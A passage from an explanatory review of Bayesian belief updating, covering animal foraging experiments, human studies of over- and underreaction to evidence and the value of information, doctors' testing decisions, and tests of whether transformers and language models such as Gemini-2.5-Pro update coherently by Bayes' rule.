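| When a Bayesian estimate, updated during the visit, falls to a fitted threshold | – | 3.54 |

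The Bayesian model did significantly better than models that used only long-run averages or only recent drops. But the comparison favoured the more complicated models. Each simple rule used the same number for a given mouse on every track and at every rate of decline, while the researchers fitted the beliefs in the last two models, and the Bayesian model's thresholds, separately to each environment. They did not test a simple rule whose threshold the mouse could relearn each day. Time since the last drop was one of the worst predictors on regular days, but it was slightly better than a fixed time on random days.

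Webb and colleagues suggest that the mice kept a general picture of the environment and adjusted it as drops arrived, without needing to compute exact Bayesian estimates. The environment changed only between sessions, so the experiment does not show how a mouse notices a change as it happens.

### Animals that follow simple rules

Biologists have identified rules that animals of some species could follow without using probabilities. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe how the ant *Leptothorax albipennis* measures a possible nest site, usually an irregular crack in a rock. The ant walks around inside for a fixed period, leaving a scent trail, then leaves and later returns to walk a different path. The smaller the space, the more often it crosses its old trail. In nests with half the area, ants crossed their trails 1.96 times as often, close to the factor of 2 that geometry predicts.

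A rule of thumb can also explain details that optimality does not. The wasp *Polistes dominulus* builds its nest one hexagonal cell at a time. If wasps only had to economise on material, 155 arrangements of up to 15 cells would be equally good. Observers have seen just 18, and some of these are not the most compact. A simple rule about where to add the next cell explains these 18 arrangements better than economy of material does.

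Larvae of the caddis fly *Plectrocnemia conspersa* appear to use a constant giving-up time, leaving a patch after a set time without catching anything. They leave at about the time their capture rate has fallen to the average for the habitat. In richer habitats they should leave while the rate is still higher, but they do not, which a constant giving-up time would explain. A larva that always gives up after ten minutes without prey will leave when catches come about ten minutes apart, however good the other patches are. The rule is close to optimal much of the time.

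Theorists have proposed that a foraging bee switches flowers after a set number of failures in a row, such as two under a "two-strikes rule". The evidence for exactly two strikes is mixed. When an experimenter varied the nectar in wild bergamot, bumblebees were more likely to leave a flower head if the last flower had little nectar, but the flower before it made no difference. In *Effects of recent experience on foraging decisions by bumble bees*, Dukas and Real (1993) found that a single flower was enough to change how far a bee flew next, but runs of two or three had an additional effect. Bees seem to rely on a very short memory without keeping a strict count.

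In one experiment, fruit flies escaping a bitter taste went to the nearest landmark first and used what they had learned only if that failed. Meda, Menti and colleagues (2021), in *A heuristic underlies the search for relief in Drosophila melanogaster*, put 40 flies one at a time in a round arena with a vertical bar on one side and a horizontal bar on the other. They stimulated the flies' taste neurons with light to produce a bitter taste everywhere except near the vertical bar, and swapped the bars on every trial. In a later test without the taste, the flies spent more time near the vertical bar, so they had learned to associate it with relief. Yet in the first ten seconds after the taste began, they went to both bars equally often. A fly's position when the taste began predicted where it would go, and the direction it was facing did not improve the prediction.

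Whether this behaviour was suboptimal depends on how much the flies trusted the bar. Suppose the bars are 10 centimetres apart and a fly is on the line between them, 2 centimetres from the horizontal one. If it is certain that the vertical bar marks safety, it should walk the 8 centimetres to it. If it is less than 80% sure, it will walk a shorter distance on average by checking the horizontal one first. An optimiser that had learned the cue imperfectly, or needed time to tell the bars apart, might therefore behave like these flies.

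### Could learned thresholds explain the results?

The main objection to the experiments with trained priors is that the animals could have learned by trial and error when to give up. Lima's woodpeckers visited dozens of logs before the test. A bird could have tried giving up after different numbers of empty holes and kept to the number that worked best, without knowing how many logs were empty.

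A woodpecker would not have to compare many numbers to decide when to give up on a log. Suppose it searches thoroughly at first and remembers only how many holes it opened to find the first food in each log that contained some. It then gives up on a log after opening the smallest number of holes that was enough at least 85% of the time. With full logs, one hole is always enough. With half-full logs, two holes are enough 76% of the time and three 89%. With quarter-full logs, five are enough 80% of the time and six 86%. The bird will therefore give up after 1, 3 and 6 empty holes, as the optimiser does.

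The bumblebee result has a similar explanation, though the bee would need a longer memory. In the variable environment, more food always follows a second reward. A bee could learn this directly, much as the squirrel in the nut example learns how long an unopened nut tends to take. Valone accepts that alternative explanations remain possible for the hummingbirds and bumblebees, because those studies did not test other ways of using information.

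To rule out trial and error, an experimenter has to test choices that the animal has had no chance to practise. Balaban-Feld and Valone raised male fruit flies where they could see females but not mate with them. In different groups, 75%, 50% or 25% of the females were of high quality. When each male could court one of two females, those from the 75% group favoured the better female most strongly and those from the 25% group least. They could not have learned this from success in mating, but males that simply compared each female with the average of those they had seen might choose in the same way.

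Great apes also tend to choose by proportion rather than quantity on the first trial. Rakoczy and colleagues let them watch someone draw a hidden item from each of two jars, then choose one of the items. One jar held 12 pieces of a preferred food and 3 of another, while the other held 100 of the preferred food and 400 of the other. Gorillas, orangutans, chimpanzees and bonobos all tended to choose the item from the first jar, though the second contained far more of the preferred food.

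In a version with tokens, Bastos and Taylor tested six kea, which are New Zealand parrots, and at least half of them chose above chance in each of three conditions. The conditions ruled out the possibility that the birds were just choosing the jar with more good tokens or avoiding the jar with more bad ones. But a bird would have chosen correctly in all three if it compared the good tokens first and the bad ones only in a tie, which is a small version of take-the-best. In these experiments the animals see the whole jar, so the experiments test whether an animal can predict a draw from known proportions, not whether it can combine a prior with later evidence.

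A test of that ability needs to combine familiar things in a new way. *Honey Bee Location- and Time-Linked Memory Use in Novel Foraging Situations* describes a simple case of transfer, in which a bee that knows what blue and yellow pansies yield finds blue and yellow chrysanthemums. A Bayesian bee would base its first expectations on the pansies, while a naive one would sample afresh. But a bee could carry over a liking for blue without using probabilities, so a good test should require an animal to combine two pieces of knowledge.

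Lima's logs could provide one. Suppose a log's colour shows whether 60% or 10% of logs of that colour are empty, and its thickness shows whether logs with food have it in half or a quarter of their holes. If a bird searches the whole log once it finds food, the best number of empty holes to open before leaving is as follows.

| | Half full if not empty | A quarter full if not empty |
|---|---|---|
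| 60% of logs empty | 3 | 6 |
| 10% of logs empty | 5 or 6 | 11 |

The experimenter would train birds on three of the combinations and watch their first visits to the fourth. If the fourth was the bottom right, a bird using Bayes' rule would open about 11 empty holes before leaving. A bird that had learned a separate threshold for each kind of log would have none for this one, and might use the threshold of 6 from a similar log. A bird that added the two adjustments it had learned would open 8 or 9, so the experiment would need many birds to distinguish Bayes' rule from a rough combination of the same information. Lin and colleagues' experiment with the coin in the pond used this design on people, who adjusted about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

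### Starlings that give up food for useless information

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, tested how much food starlings would give up for information. The birds chose between two keys. One led to food in 20% of trials, and as soon as a bird pecked it, a colour showed whether food was coming. The other led to food in 50% of trials, but its colours did not show whether food was coming. Either way, the bird waited ten seconds and could do nothing to change the outcome. Since the information could not affect any later choice, its value was zero, and an exact optimiser would choose the 50% key.

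The six starlings in the first experiment chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. Pigeons had made the same choice in earlier experiments. The starlings' preference was just as strong when the informative key gave food in only 10% of trials. At 5% they still chose it about three times in four on average, though the birds varied a lot. They abandoned it only when it never gave food.

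The birds understood the colours. When the researchers let them choose between the colours directly, they preferred the one that meant certain food to those that meant a 50% chance, and preferred those to the one that meant no food. Their choice of key depended on when the information came. When the informative key showed its colour only at the end of the ten seconds, a new group of birds almost always chose the 50% key.

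Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by how wild predators use such information. A predator that can tell its prey will escape gives up the chase and looks for something else. Suppose that a chase takes ten seconds and that one kind of prey shows at once whether it will escape. A predator that can catch 20% of these animals chases only those, so it spends ten seconds chasing for each catch. If another kind gives no such sign and the predator catches half, it spends 20 seconds chasing for each catch. The starlings in the laboratory had to sit through waits they knew were hopeless. Wild animals rarely do, so there has been little natural selection for counting that time as a loss.

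This explanation also requires the birds to ignore the time spent searching between chases. If a predator searches for 25 seconds before each encounter, which was the gap between trials in the experiment, it catches about 0.44 informative prey a minute, compared with 0.86 of the other kind. With these numbers, specialising in the informative prey gives a higher catch rate only if the search takes less than about 3.3 seconds.

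The researchers argue that wild predators mostly meet prey one at a time, so they usually decide whether to chase an animal or keep looking, not which of two kinds to chase. The time a starling took to peck each key when it appeared alone supports this, because it predicted which key the bird would choose when both appeared. Experimenters could test the explanation further by letting the birds cancel a wait once they know no food is coming. With 25 seconds between trials, an optimiser would still choose the 50% key, while a starling that ignores search time should keep choosing the informative one.

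## Experiments and field data on people

People come close to Bayesian predictions when they combine sight and touch. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. Ernst and Banks made the view noisier in some trials. They also made the seen height differ slightly from the felt height to measure how much weight people gave to each sense.

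If the two senses make independent, normally distributed errors, a Bayesian with no strong prior about the height weights each sense in inverse proportion to the variance of its errors. If the standard error is 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch, sight should get 80% of the weight, and the combined estimate has a standard error of 0.89 millimetres, slightly better than sight alone. If a noisier view raises the standard error of sight to 2 millimetres, each sense should get half the weight.

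Ernst and Banks measured people's errors when they used sight or touch alone, and used those errors to predict how much weight people would give each sense, and how large their errors would be, when they used both. The predictions had no adjustable parameters but matched the results closely. People relied more on touch as the view got noisier, and judged more reliably with both senses than with either alone.

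This task tests only how people weigh two pieces of evidence against each other, not how they weigh evidence against a prior. When weighing evidence against a prior, Lin and colleagues' participants made only about half the adjustment that Bayes' rule requires. People have also had a lifetime of practice at looking at things while touching them, but they make systematic mistakes when the evidence comes as numbers.

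### Weak and strong evidence

Most laboratory experiments have found that people underreact to new evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suspected that this was because experimenters had mostly used strong evidence. In earlier studies that used a single signal about two possibilities, the signal was correct at least 60% of the time.

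In their first experiment, Augenblick and colleagues showed 500 people a card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more spades, and the other had correspondingly more diamonds. Participants stated the probability that the card came from each deck. The card's suit indicated the correct deck between 50.5% and about 95% of the time, depending on the decks. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the exact probabilities hard to work out.

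Nearly everyone moved their belief in the right direction. But people treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as about two thirds as strong. A simple curve fits the averages:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the logarithm of the odds that the card gives in favour of one deck. The curve gives a belief of 56.5% after a card that is right 55% of the time, but only 83% after one that is right 90% of the time. People overreact to cards with an accuracy below about 64% and underreact to more accurate ones.

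Augenblick and colleagues think that people know which outcome the evidence favours but have only a rough idea of how strong it is, so they move their estimate of its strength towards a typical value. That would make them overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This pattern was stronger in people who had done fewer rounds of the task or scored lower on a test of reflective thinking. It also appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of the result, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth.

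Nobody knows the correct probabilities in markets, so to look for the same pattern there, the researchers compared how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For an exact Bayesian, movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

In the patch example, uncertainty starts at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and falls to zero once the animal discovers what the patch contains. The optimiser's belief moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 after the scent, and later to 1 or 0. Its average total movement is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. An animal that overreacted by moving to 0.9 or 0.1 would average 0.33, because its belief would have further to move back when it was wrong. An animal that moved only to 0.65 or 0.35 would average 0.205.

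Augenblick and colleagues applied the test to bets on about 260,000 sporting events and to roughly 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. The probabilities implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and a day's news was weak evidence about it. Closer to the outcome, they generally moved too little or about the right amount. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so these findings are less direct evidence than the experiment with cards.

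### Simple and complex problems

People also react differently when there are more possibilities to consider. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, showed 3,856 people balls drawn from bags with known proportions of red and blue. The number of bags ranged from two to eleven. After each ball, participants stated the probability of every bag and could earn $10 for an answer within 3% of the correct one.

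Suppose a ball is drawn from one of two equally likely bags, one with 70% red balls and one with 30%. If the ball is red, the probability that it came from the redder bag should rise from 50% to 70%. If there are also equally likely bags with 40%, 50% and 60% red balls, a red ball should raise the probability of the reddest bag only from 20% to 28%.

With two equally likely bags and signals that were correct 60% to 90% of the time, people underreacted on average. With three bags they overreacted, and they overreacted more with five than with four. In a separate test with two bags and a signal that was correct only 51% of the time, they overreacted slightly, as Augenblick and colleagues' results would suggest.

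Ba and colleagues explain this by two mental limits. People faced with many bags pay most attention to the one that best matches the ball they have seen, so they give it too much probability. They also process the evidence imprecisely, which pulls their answers towards equal probabilities. Imprecision has the larger effect with two bags, but the narrow focus distorts beliefs more when there are more bags, because more of the probability should go to those in the middle.

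Further experiments support the role of attention. Most participants looked first at the bag that best matched the ball, and limiting their attention made them overreact more. Without the cue that drew attention to a matching bag, participants underreacted even with five bags. In a later paper, *The Role of Representational and Computational Complexity in Belief Formation*, Ba and colleagues found that without such cues, more complex problems produce more underreaction. So complexity leads to overreaction only if something draws attention to an extreme possibility.

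People also made mistakes about evidence that they expected. Suppose a ball is drawn from one of two bags, and there is a 70% chance that it is the bag with 60% red balls rather than the one with 40%. If the ball is red, that chance should rise to about 78%. After balls that supported the more likely bag, nearly 30% of answers moved in the wrong direction, almost three times as many as after other balls.

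Researchers do not yet agree on a single explanation for these findings. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* proposes that people first estimate the strength of the evidence from experience, then adjust that estimate too little because they notice only some features of the problem.

People can also make large individual errors even when their average is accurate. In *Belief Updating*, Barron found that participants' average response to financial news was very close to Bayesian, but that individuals differed. If half of a group overreacts and the other half underreacts, the average may be right even though free information harms some of the overreactors.

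### Who uses take-the-best

Most choices make it hard to tell whether people use take-the-best, a rule that decides by the most valid cue that differs between the options. When the other cues agree with the best one, every sensible rule gives the same answer. Questions are informative when the best cue favours one option and several weaker cues favour the other.

In four experiments with 210 participants, published in 2000, Arndt Bröder classified people's strategies from their patterns of choices. The first experiment showed that take-the-best does not describe everyone. Bröder classified up to 28% of participants in the second experiment and 53% in the third as users of the rule. The fourth indicated that people switch to take-the-best when they have to pay for cues.

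When cues must be paid for, take-the-best can be the right strategy for a Bayesian too. Suppose a correct choice between two options earns 100 points, and three independent cues are right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time. The best cue alone raises the chance of a correct choice from 50% to 75%. The other two should overrule it if they both disagree with it, but using all three raises the chance only to 78.5%. If each cue costs 3 points, a Bayesian should buy only the best one.

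In a later experiment with a simulated stock market, Bröder found that more people used take-the-best when it earned more than weighing all the cues did. This suggests that people choose rules partly by how much they earn. A person who stops after one cue may be following a fixed habit, or may have learned that further cues are not worth their price. An experimenter can distinguish the two by changing the price or accuracy of the cues and seeing whether the person starts to look at more of them.

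### Can anyone refute a Bayesian model of the mind?

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis repeated the complaint that researchers choose priors freely, and said the same of the payoffs and the assumed accuracy of the evidence. They also objected that researchers seldom compare their models with non-Bayesian ones, which might fit equally well.

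Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied that the critics had confused a framework with the models built in it. They regard Bayesian probability as a language for stating theories about the mind, and argue that experiments can refute only particular models stated in that language, which specify a prior and make predictions. They also denied that Bayesian researchers generally believe people are optimal.

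In the size-weight illusion, people lift two objects of equal weight and the smaller one feels heavier. Larger objects are usually heavier, so a Bayesian who combined this expectation with the evidence from lifting should feel the larger one as heavier. In 2010 Jordan Brayanov and Maurice Smith called the illusion "anti-Bayesian". In 2016 Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams offered a Bayesian explanation that used different prior assumptions, about how the densities of objects compare.

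The later model may be right, but the illusion alone cannot confirm it, because the model was built to explain the illusion. Researchers could test it by measuring the densities of everyday objects, or by changing people's experience of density and checking whether the illusion changes as predicted. Griffiths and colleagues are right that a specific model can fail such tests. Ernst and Banks's model could have failed too, because they measured the errors of each sense separately before predicting how people would combine the senses.

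### Acting on a few mental samples

People might also be roughly Bayesian without calculating whole probability distributions. Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed in *One and Done?* (2014) that people imagine a few possibilities, drawn in proportion to their posterior probabilities, and act on those. If one of two options has a 70% chance of being right, someone who imagines only one possibility will choose that option 70% of the time and be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. An optimiser will always choose it and be right in 70%.

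Even so, a few samples can be enough. Suppose a person faces many choices between two options, and the probability that the first is correct is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the person would be right if they followed the majority of the samples.

| Samples per decision | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| 1 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 70% |
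| 5 | 71.4% |
| Unlimited | 75% |

The first sample provides two thirds of the possible improvement. If samples take time, a person may earn more by deciding quickly and moving on to the next problem. In this example, one sample gives the most correct choices per minute when carrying out a decision takes between 3 and 39 times as long as drawing a sample. Above 39 times, three or more samples are better.

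This proposal could explain why averages often look more Bayesian than individuals do. If each member of a large group drew one sample, the distribution of their answers would match the posterior even though no single person's answer did. But the samples have to come from roughly the right distribution, and drawing them can be as hard as the exact calculation. The proposal explains how people could use a posterior with little computation once they have samples from it, but not how they would get those samples.

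### What people pay for a better signal

Mistakes in updating should also affect what people will pay for information. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, tested this with a task in which people bet on which of two states was true. Participants said how much they valued signals of different quality and, in a separate task, what they would believe after seeing a signal. Ambuehl and Li could therefore check whether each person's valuations followed from their own updating.

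Ambuehl and Li found that participants undervalued better signals relative to worse ones and disproportionately preferred signals that might bring certainty. They attribute both biases mainly to how people update their beliefs. People whose beliefs moved a lot in one of the two tasks also tended to respond strongly to information in the other.

The curve from the card experiment shows how updating could produce both biases. Suppose a correct guess between two equally likely states earns 100 points. A signal that is right 90% of the time is then worth 40 points, because it raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 90%. Someone who expects to be only 83% sure after seeing it will value it at 33 points.

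The last column of the table comes from another experiment with the same prize. Je and Jeong (2025), in *Does the Size of the Signal Space Matter?*, asked 130 people for the highest price they would pay for signals of varying accuracy.

| Accuracy of the signal | True value | Value if beliefs follow the curve | Average price offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 10.9 | 24.8 |
| 80% | 30 | 25.5 | 24.1 |
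| 90% | 40 | 33.2 | 37.8 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 38.0 |

According to the curve, an improvement from 60% to 90% seems worth about 22 points when it is really worth 30, and one from 90% to certainty seems worth 17 when it is really worth 10. Ambuehl and Li found this combination.

The prices in the last column differ from the curve because people offered more than twice the true value for the weakest signal and almost nothing extra for certainty. Across all eight signals in the experiment, each additional point of true value raised the average offer by only about a quarter of a point.

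Misuse of Bayes' rule cannot easily explain this, because participants did not need the rule. They were betting on the colour of a ball from a hidden box, and the signal revealed which box it was. If the box contained six red balls and four blue ones, they could see that red had a 60% chance. Some people may have avoided naming very low or very high prices, which would make the average offers more alike than their real valuations.

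People will also pay for a signal that cannot help them. In *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2020), participants guessed which of two urns a ball came from, then stated a price for seeing another ball. After one white ball, a second can at most tie the evidence, so it is worth nothing to a Bayesian. Participants still put a positive price on it, and their prices overall were well above the Bayesian benchmark.

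### Curiosity and overconfidence

Curiosity may explain some of this overpayment. In Je and Jeong's main experiment, 179 people could buy signals that all raised the chance of winning from 50% to 70%. The signals differed only in how many boxes they distinguished. People offered an average of 23.6 points when there were two boxes and 29.8 when there were five, although the signal was worth 20 points in both cases.

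Je and Jeong suggest that people value a reduction in uncertainty for its own sake. If a ball comes from one of two boxes of ten, one with seven red balls and the other with seven blue, learning which box it is reduces uncertainty about the colour by about 0.12 bits. With three boxes of ten, containing eight red balls, five of each colour and eight blue, the reduction averages about 0.19 bits, even though learning the box improves the chance of winning by the same amount in both cases.

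When the signal came free with the bet, the number of boxes did not significantly affect what people would pay for the bet. So people did not simply think that a game with more boxes was better. Je and Jeong explain the contrast by assuming that people compare an outcome with what they already expect, so a free signal no longer counts as a gain.

Outside such games, people also care about how information will make them feel. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* reports five experiments with 2,361 people. Participants were more inclined to get information when it felt important, even if it could not help with a decision, and when they expected good news. The starlings that gave up food to learn an outcome early also wanted information they could not use. The optimiser's definition of the value of information leaves out any pleasure or distress from knowing.

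Overconfidence can have the opposite effect and make useful information look worthless. Suppose a person's first guess has a 70% chance of being right, and an independent test is right 80% of the time. Switching whenever the test contradicts the guess raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%. But someone who is wrongly 90% sure of the guess will never switch, so the test seems worthless to them. Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) found in an experiment that people update less when they overestimate the accuracy of their own beliefs.

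### Buying information about house prices

Outside the laboratory, people choosing information also have to judge which source is best. *Expectations with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Fuster, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2018) studied this in a national survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Respondents predicted the typical price of an American home at the end of the year. Later in the survey they could see one piece of information and predict again. A prediction within 1% of the actual price gave them a one in ten chance of a reward, which was $100 for half of them and $10 for the rest.

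Of all respondents, 45.5% chose to see a forecast by housing experts, 28% the price change over the past year and 22% the change over the past ten years, while 4.5% chose to see none of these. In the years before the survey, the expert forecasts had predicted prices best and the ten-year changes worst. Respondents with more education or better numerical skills were more likely to choose the expert forecast.

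On average, respondents would give up $4.16 to see the information they preferred. Those who could win $100 would give up about 20% more than those who could win $10. People therefore responded to the stakes in the right direction, but the possible benefit was ten times as large, since the reward was worth at most $10 on average with the larger prize and at most $1 with the smaller one.

Part of the reason may be that the survey capped choices at $5, which limited how far apart the two groups could be. People may also have wanted the information for decisions about their own homes. Fuster and colleagues did not measure those benefits, so the $4.16 does not show that people overpaid.

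Respondents who were more certain of their original prediction were willing to pay more for information and gave it more weight when they got it. This is surprising because, for a fixed decision, a Bayesian with a more precise prior should give new evidence less weight. Fuster and colleagues suggest that some people care more about house prices, so they had already learned more and still wanted to know more. Comparing certain and uncertain people therefore mixes the effect of the prior with the effect of how much the information is worth to them.

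Making information cheaper also did not bring people's predictions closer together. People who saw the same figure moved their predictions towards it, but different groups chose figures that were far apart. In politics and health, people often choose sources that suit their views. *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) cites experiments on COVID-19 in which people preferred information that matched their ideology and updated their beliefs more when they received the kind they preferred.

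### Exploring when benefits are rare

People often aren't told the possible benefits of exploring and have to learn them from experience. Kinneret Teodorescu and Ido Erev studied this in 2014 by having people choose repeatedly between familiar and new options. People explored too little when new options were good on average but usually disappointing, and too much when new options were bad on average but usually pleasant.

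The researchers suggest that people rely on a small sample of similar past experiences. Suppose a new option yields 10 points one time in ten and otherwise loses 1, while a familiar one yields nothing. Exploring gains 0.1 points on average. But someone who recalls three random past attempts has a 73% chance of recalling only losses, and will then stay with the familiar option. If the signs are reversed, exploring loses 0.1 points on average, but 73% of such samples contain only gains.

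These results support the part of Field and Bonsall's argument that concerns typical experience. They also show that people are not generally reluctant to explore. The same reliance on small samples can lead people to explore too much or too little, depending on whether the common result is better or worse than the average.

An experimenter or employer could use this to encourage worthwhile checking. Suppose an inspector finds a serious fault in one machine out of a hundred. Experience alone will tend to discourage inspections, but a small reward for each completed inspection would make the typical experience good. The reward would also encourage pointless inspections if the person offering it had overestimated their benefit.

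### Which patients doctors test

Emergency doctors must decide which patients to test for a blocked artery in the heart. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, compares these decisions with the predictions of a machine-learning model trained on hospital records to estimate each patient's risk. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk, who rarely benefited, and failed to test many with a high predicted risk, some of whom soon had a heart attack or died.

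Mullainathan and Obermeyer valued tests for blocked arteries by the treatments that followed. Such a test helps mainly if it leads to a treatment such as a stent, which holds the artery open, or bypass surgery. They counted how often tested patients received these treatments and used results from clinical trials to convert the treatments into years of life gained, which they could then compare with the costs.

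The cost of testing per year of life gained depends heavily on the share of tests that lead to treatment. Suppose a test costs $4,000 and a treatment adds one year of life, ignoring the cost of the treatment. If one test in five leads to treatment, testing costs $20,000 per year of life gained. If only one in a hundred does, it costs $400,000. In the actual data, testing cost about $90,000 per year of life on average, which many health economists would accept, but more than a million dollars in the group with the lowest predicted risk.

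This method does not work for untested patients, because they have no test results. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked whether these patients had heart trouble or died in the following weeks. They also compared shifts, since some teams test more than others and patients do not choose which team is on duty. Arriving during a shift with more testing made little difference for patients in general, but it reduced the chance of dying for those with the highest predicted risk.

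The comparison between shifts matters because doctors know things that the records leave out. A doctor may see that a patient with a high predicted risk is too frail for surgery, or that the pain comes from a pulled muscle. If doctors had left high-risk patients untested only for such reasons, more testing should not have helped. But the comparison gives an average for patients whose testing depends on the team, so it cannot show that a doctor was wrong about any one of them. Teams that test more may also provide better care in other ways.

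The method may also undervalue some tests and overvalue others. A negative result can reassure a patient or lead a doctor to look for another cause, and counting stents and operations misses these benefits. But some patients who receive a stent may gain less from it than trial participants did.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that the doctors misjudged risk. Financial incentives could explain why doctors test too many people, but they don't easily explain why the same doctors fail to test the patients who need it most. The doctors' choices fitted a simpler model of risk than the one that best predicted outcomes, and they gave too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain. This resembles a rule of thumb that uses a few prominent cues.

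However, the doctors never stated their probabilities, so the study cannot fully separate mistaken beliefs from other reasons for the same choices. A doctor who fears blame for missing a heart attack might order the test despite knowing that the patient's risk is low. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking doctors for a probability before they decide, then checking whether the probability is accurate and whether the decision follows from it.

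The estimates also depend on what doctors currently do with test results, so they measure the realised value of information, averaged over groups of patients. If a hospital started testing more high-risk patients but its doctors were slow to treat them, the additional tests would be worth less than estimated.

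## Tests of whether AI models update beliefs by Bayes' rule

A neural network trained only to predict what comes next can learn to make Bayesian predictions without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. Suppose a network is given the results of several independent sniffs at one patch and outputs the probability that the next scent will be strong. As before, half of all patches are rich and the scent is correct 80% of the time, so after one strong scent the patch is rich with probability 0.8. The Bayesian probability of another strong scent is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

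The network may not represent rich and poor patches, but in its training data a second strong scent follows the first 68% of the time. Training usually adjusts a network to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what came next. After one strong scent, the average penalty is lowest, at 0.904 bits, when the network gives a second strong scent a probability of 0.68. The penalty averages 0.962 bits at a probability of 0.8 and 1 bit at 0.5.

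*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves in general that the predictor with the lowest average penalty is the Bayesian one whose prior matches how often each kind of case occurs in training. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent this predictor, so it doesn't show that any real network learns it. The predictions can also be wrong where cases occur at different rates than in training. In a region where one patch in ten is rich, the correct probability that a patch is rich after one strong scent is about 0.38. A network trained in a richer region that could not tell it had moved would still predict 0.68, like an animal with an outdated inherited rule.

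### Small networks and known posteriors

Agarwal and colleagues tested what real networks learn by training small ones on problems with a known posterior and far too many cases to memorise. In one problem, a secret code pairs each of 20 symbols with a symbol from the same set, and no two symbols share a match. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, so the network has to infer each new one from the pairs it is given. After 12 pairs, an exact Bayesian divides its probability equally among the eight unused symbols, which leaves log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty about the next match.

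A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to follow Bayes' rule almost perfectly. It had 2.7 million adjustable parameters, and its uncertainty differed from the exact value by an average of 0.003 bits. A simpler feedforward network of the same size was off by 1.85 bits.

In another problem, a hidden state moves between five values, much as food supply switched between plentiful and scarce in the foraging simulations. The network is given the probabilities that govern the state and its signals, and updates its prediction after each signal. The transformer was trained on series of 20 signals, and its average error on new series of that length was 0.000075 bits. On series of 50, the error was still only 0.029 bits.

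A model can closely match Bayes' rule on series of the length it was trained on and still fail on longer ones. In one version of the transformer, the researchers removed attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier parts of its input, from the last two layers. After training, this version's error was 0.0016 bits on series of 20, the training length, but 0.56 bits on series of 30 and 1.79 on series of 50. The full transformer was also almost exactly Bayesian at the training length, and the procedure it learned worked well beyond that length.

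The design of the network also matters. An LSTM, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, cracked the codes about as well as a transformer, but its error in tracking the moving state was 0.41 bits, no better than the feedforward network's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that cracking a code only requires keeping a growing list of used symbols, whereas tracking a moving state requires revising the whole belief at every step. Mamba, a newer design without attention, tracked the moving state better than a transformer of similar size.

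These networks each learned one kind of problem, and the test problems came from the same source as the training problems. A language model learns from many kinds of text, and nobody knows the correct posterior for most of that text.

### Betting against a language model

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry, Luckeciano Melo and Yarin Gal began by testing whether the probabilities given by general-purpose language models were coherent, using an old argument about bets. If someone's probabilities break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets that each look fair to them but together lose them money whatever happens.

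Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026. In a separate chat, it gave an 88% chance that China would not. A bettor with these probabilities would pay 35 cents for a bet that returns $1 if China does either and 88 cents for one that returns $1 if it does neither. Exactly one bet pays out, so the bettor spends $1.23 to get $1 back and loses 23 cents whatever happens.

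The researchers tested three models on 30 sets of questions. Some sets asked about an event and its opposite, some compared broader events with narrower ones, and some worded the same question in two ways. When each question had its own chat, most models gave inconsistent answers more than half the time for each type of set. When all the questions in a set were in one chat, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent answers in 3 of the 30 sets and Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model, in 1.

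The results for separate chats partly reflect a strict test, which counts any discrepancy. The models' answers include some randomness, so a model could fail by answering 60% once and 61% the next time. But some of the gaps were 20 points or more. The test is also fairly easy to pass within one chat, because if the model's earlier answer of 35% is in the chat, it only has to subtract that from 100%.

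### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested how models update their beliefs. A model played 20 Questions, trying to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. There is no official probability that the answer to "Does it swim?" is yes for a particular animal, so the researchers asked the model for such probabilities. They combined these by Bayes' rule to see whether the model's beliefs followed from its own judgements.

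In their other task, ProteinWorld, the model must identify a fictional protein by running experiments on it. The model receives the prior probability of each protein and formulas for how likely each measurement is, so the researchers can independently calculate the correct posterior and compare the model's beliefs with it. They created five worlds, each with eight proteins and six experiments, and used each protein as the answer once.

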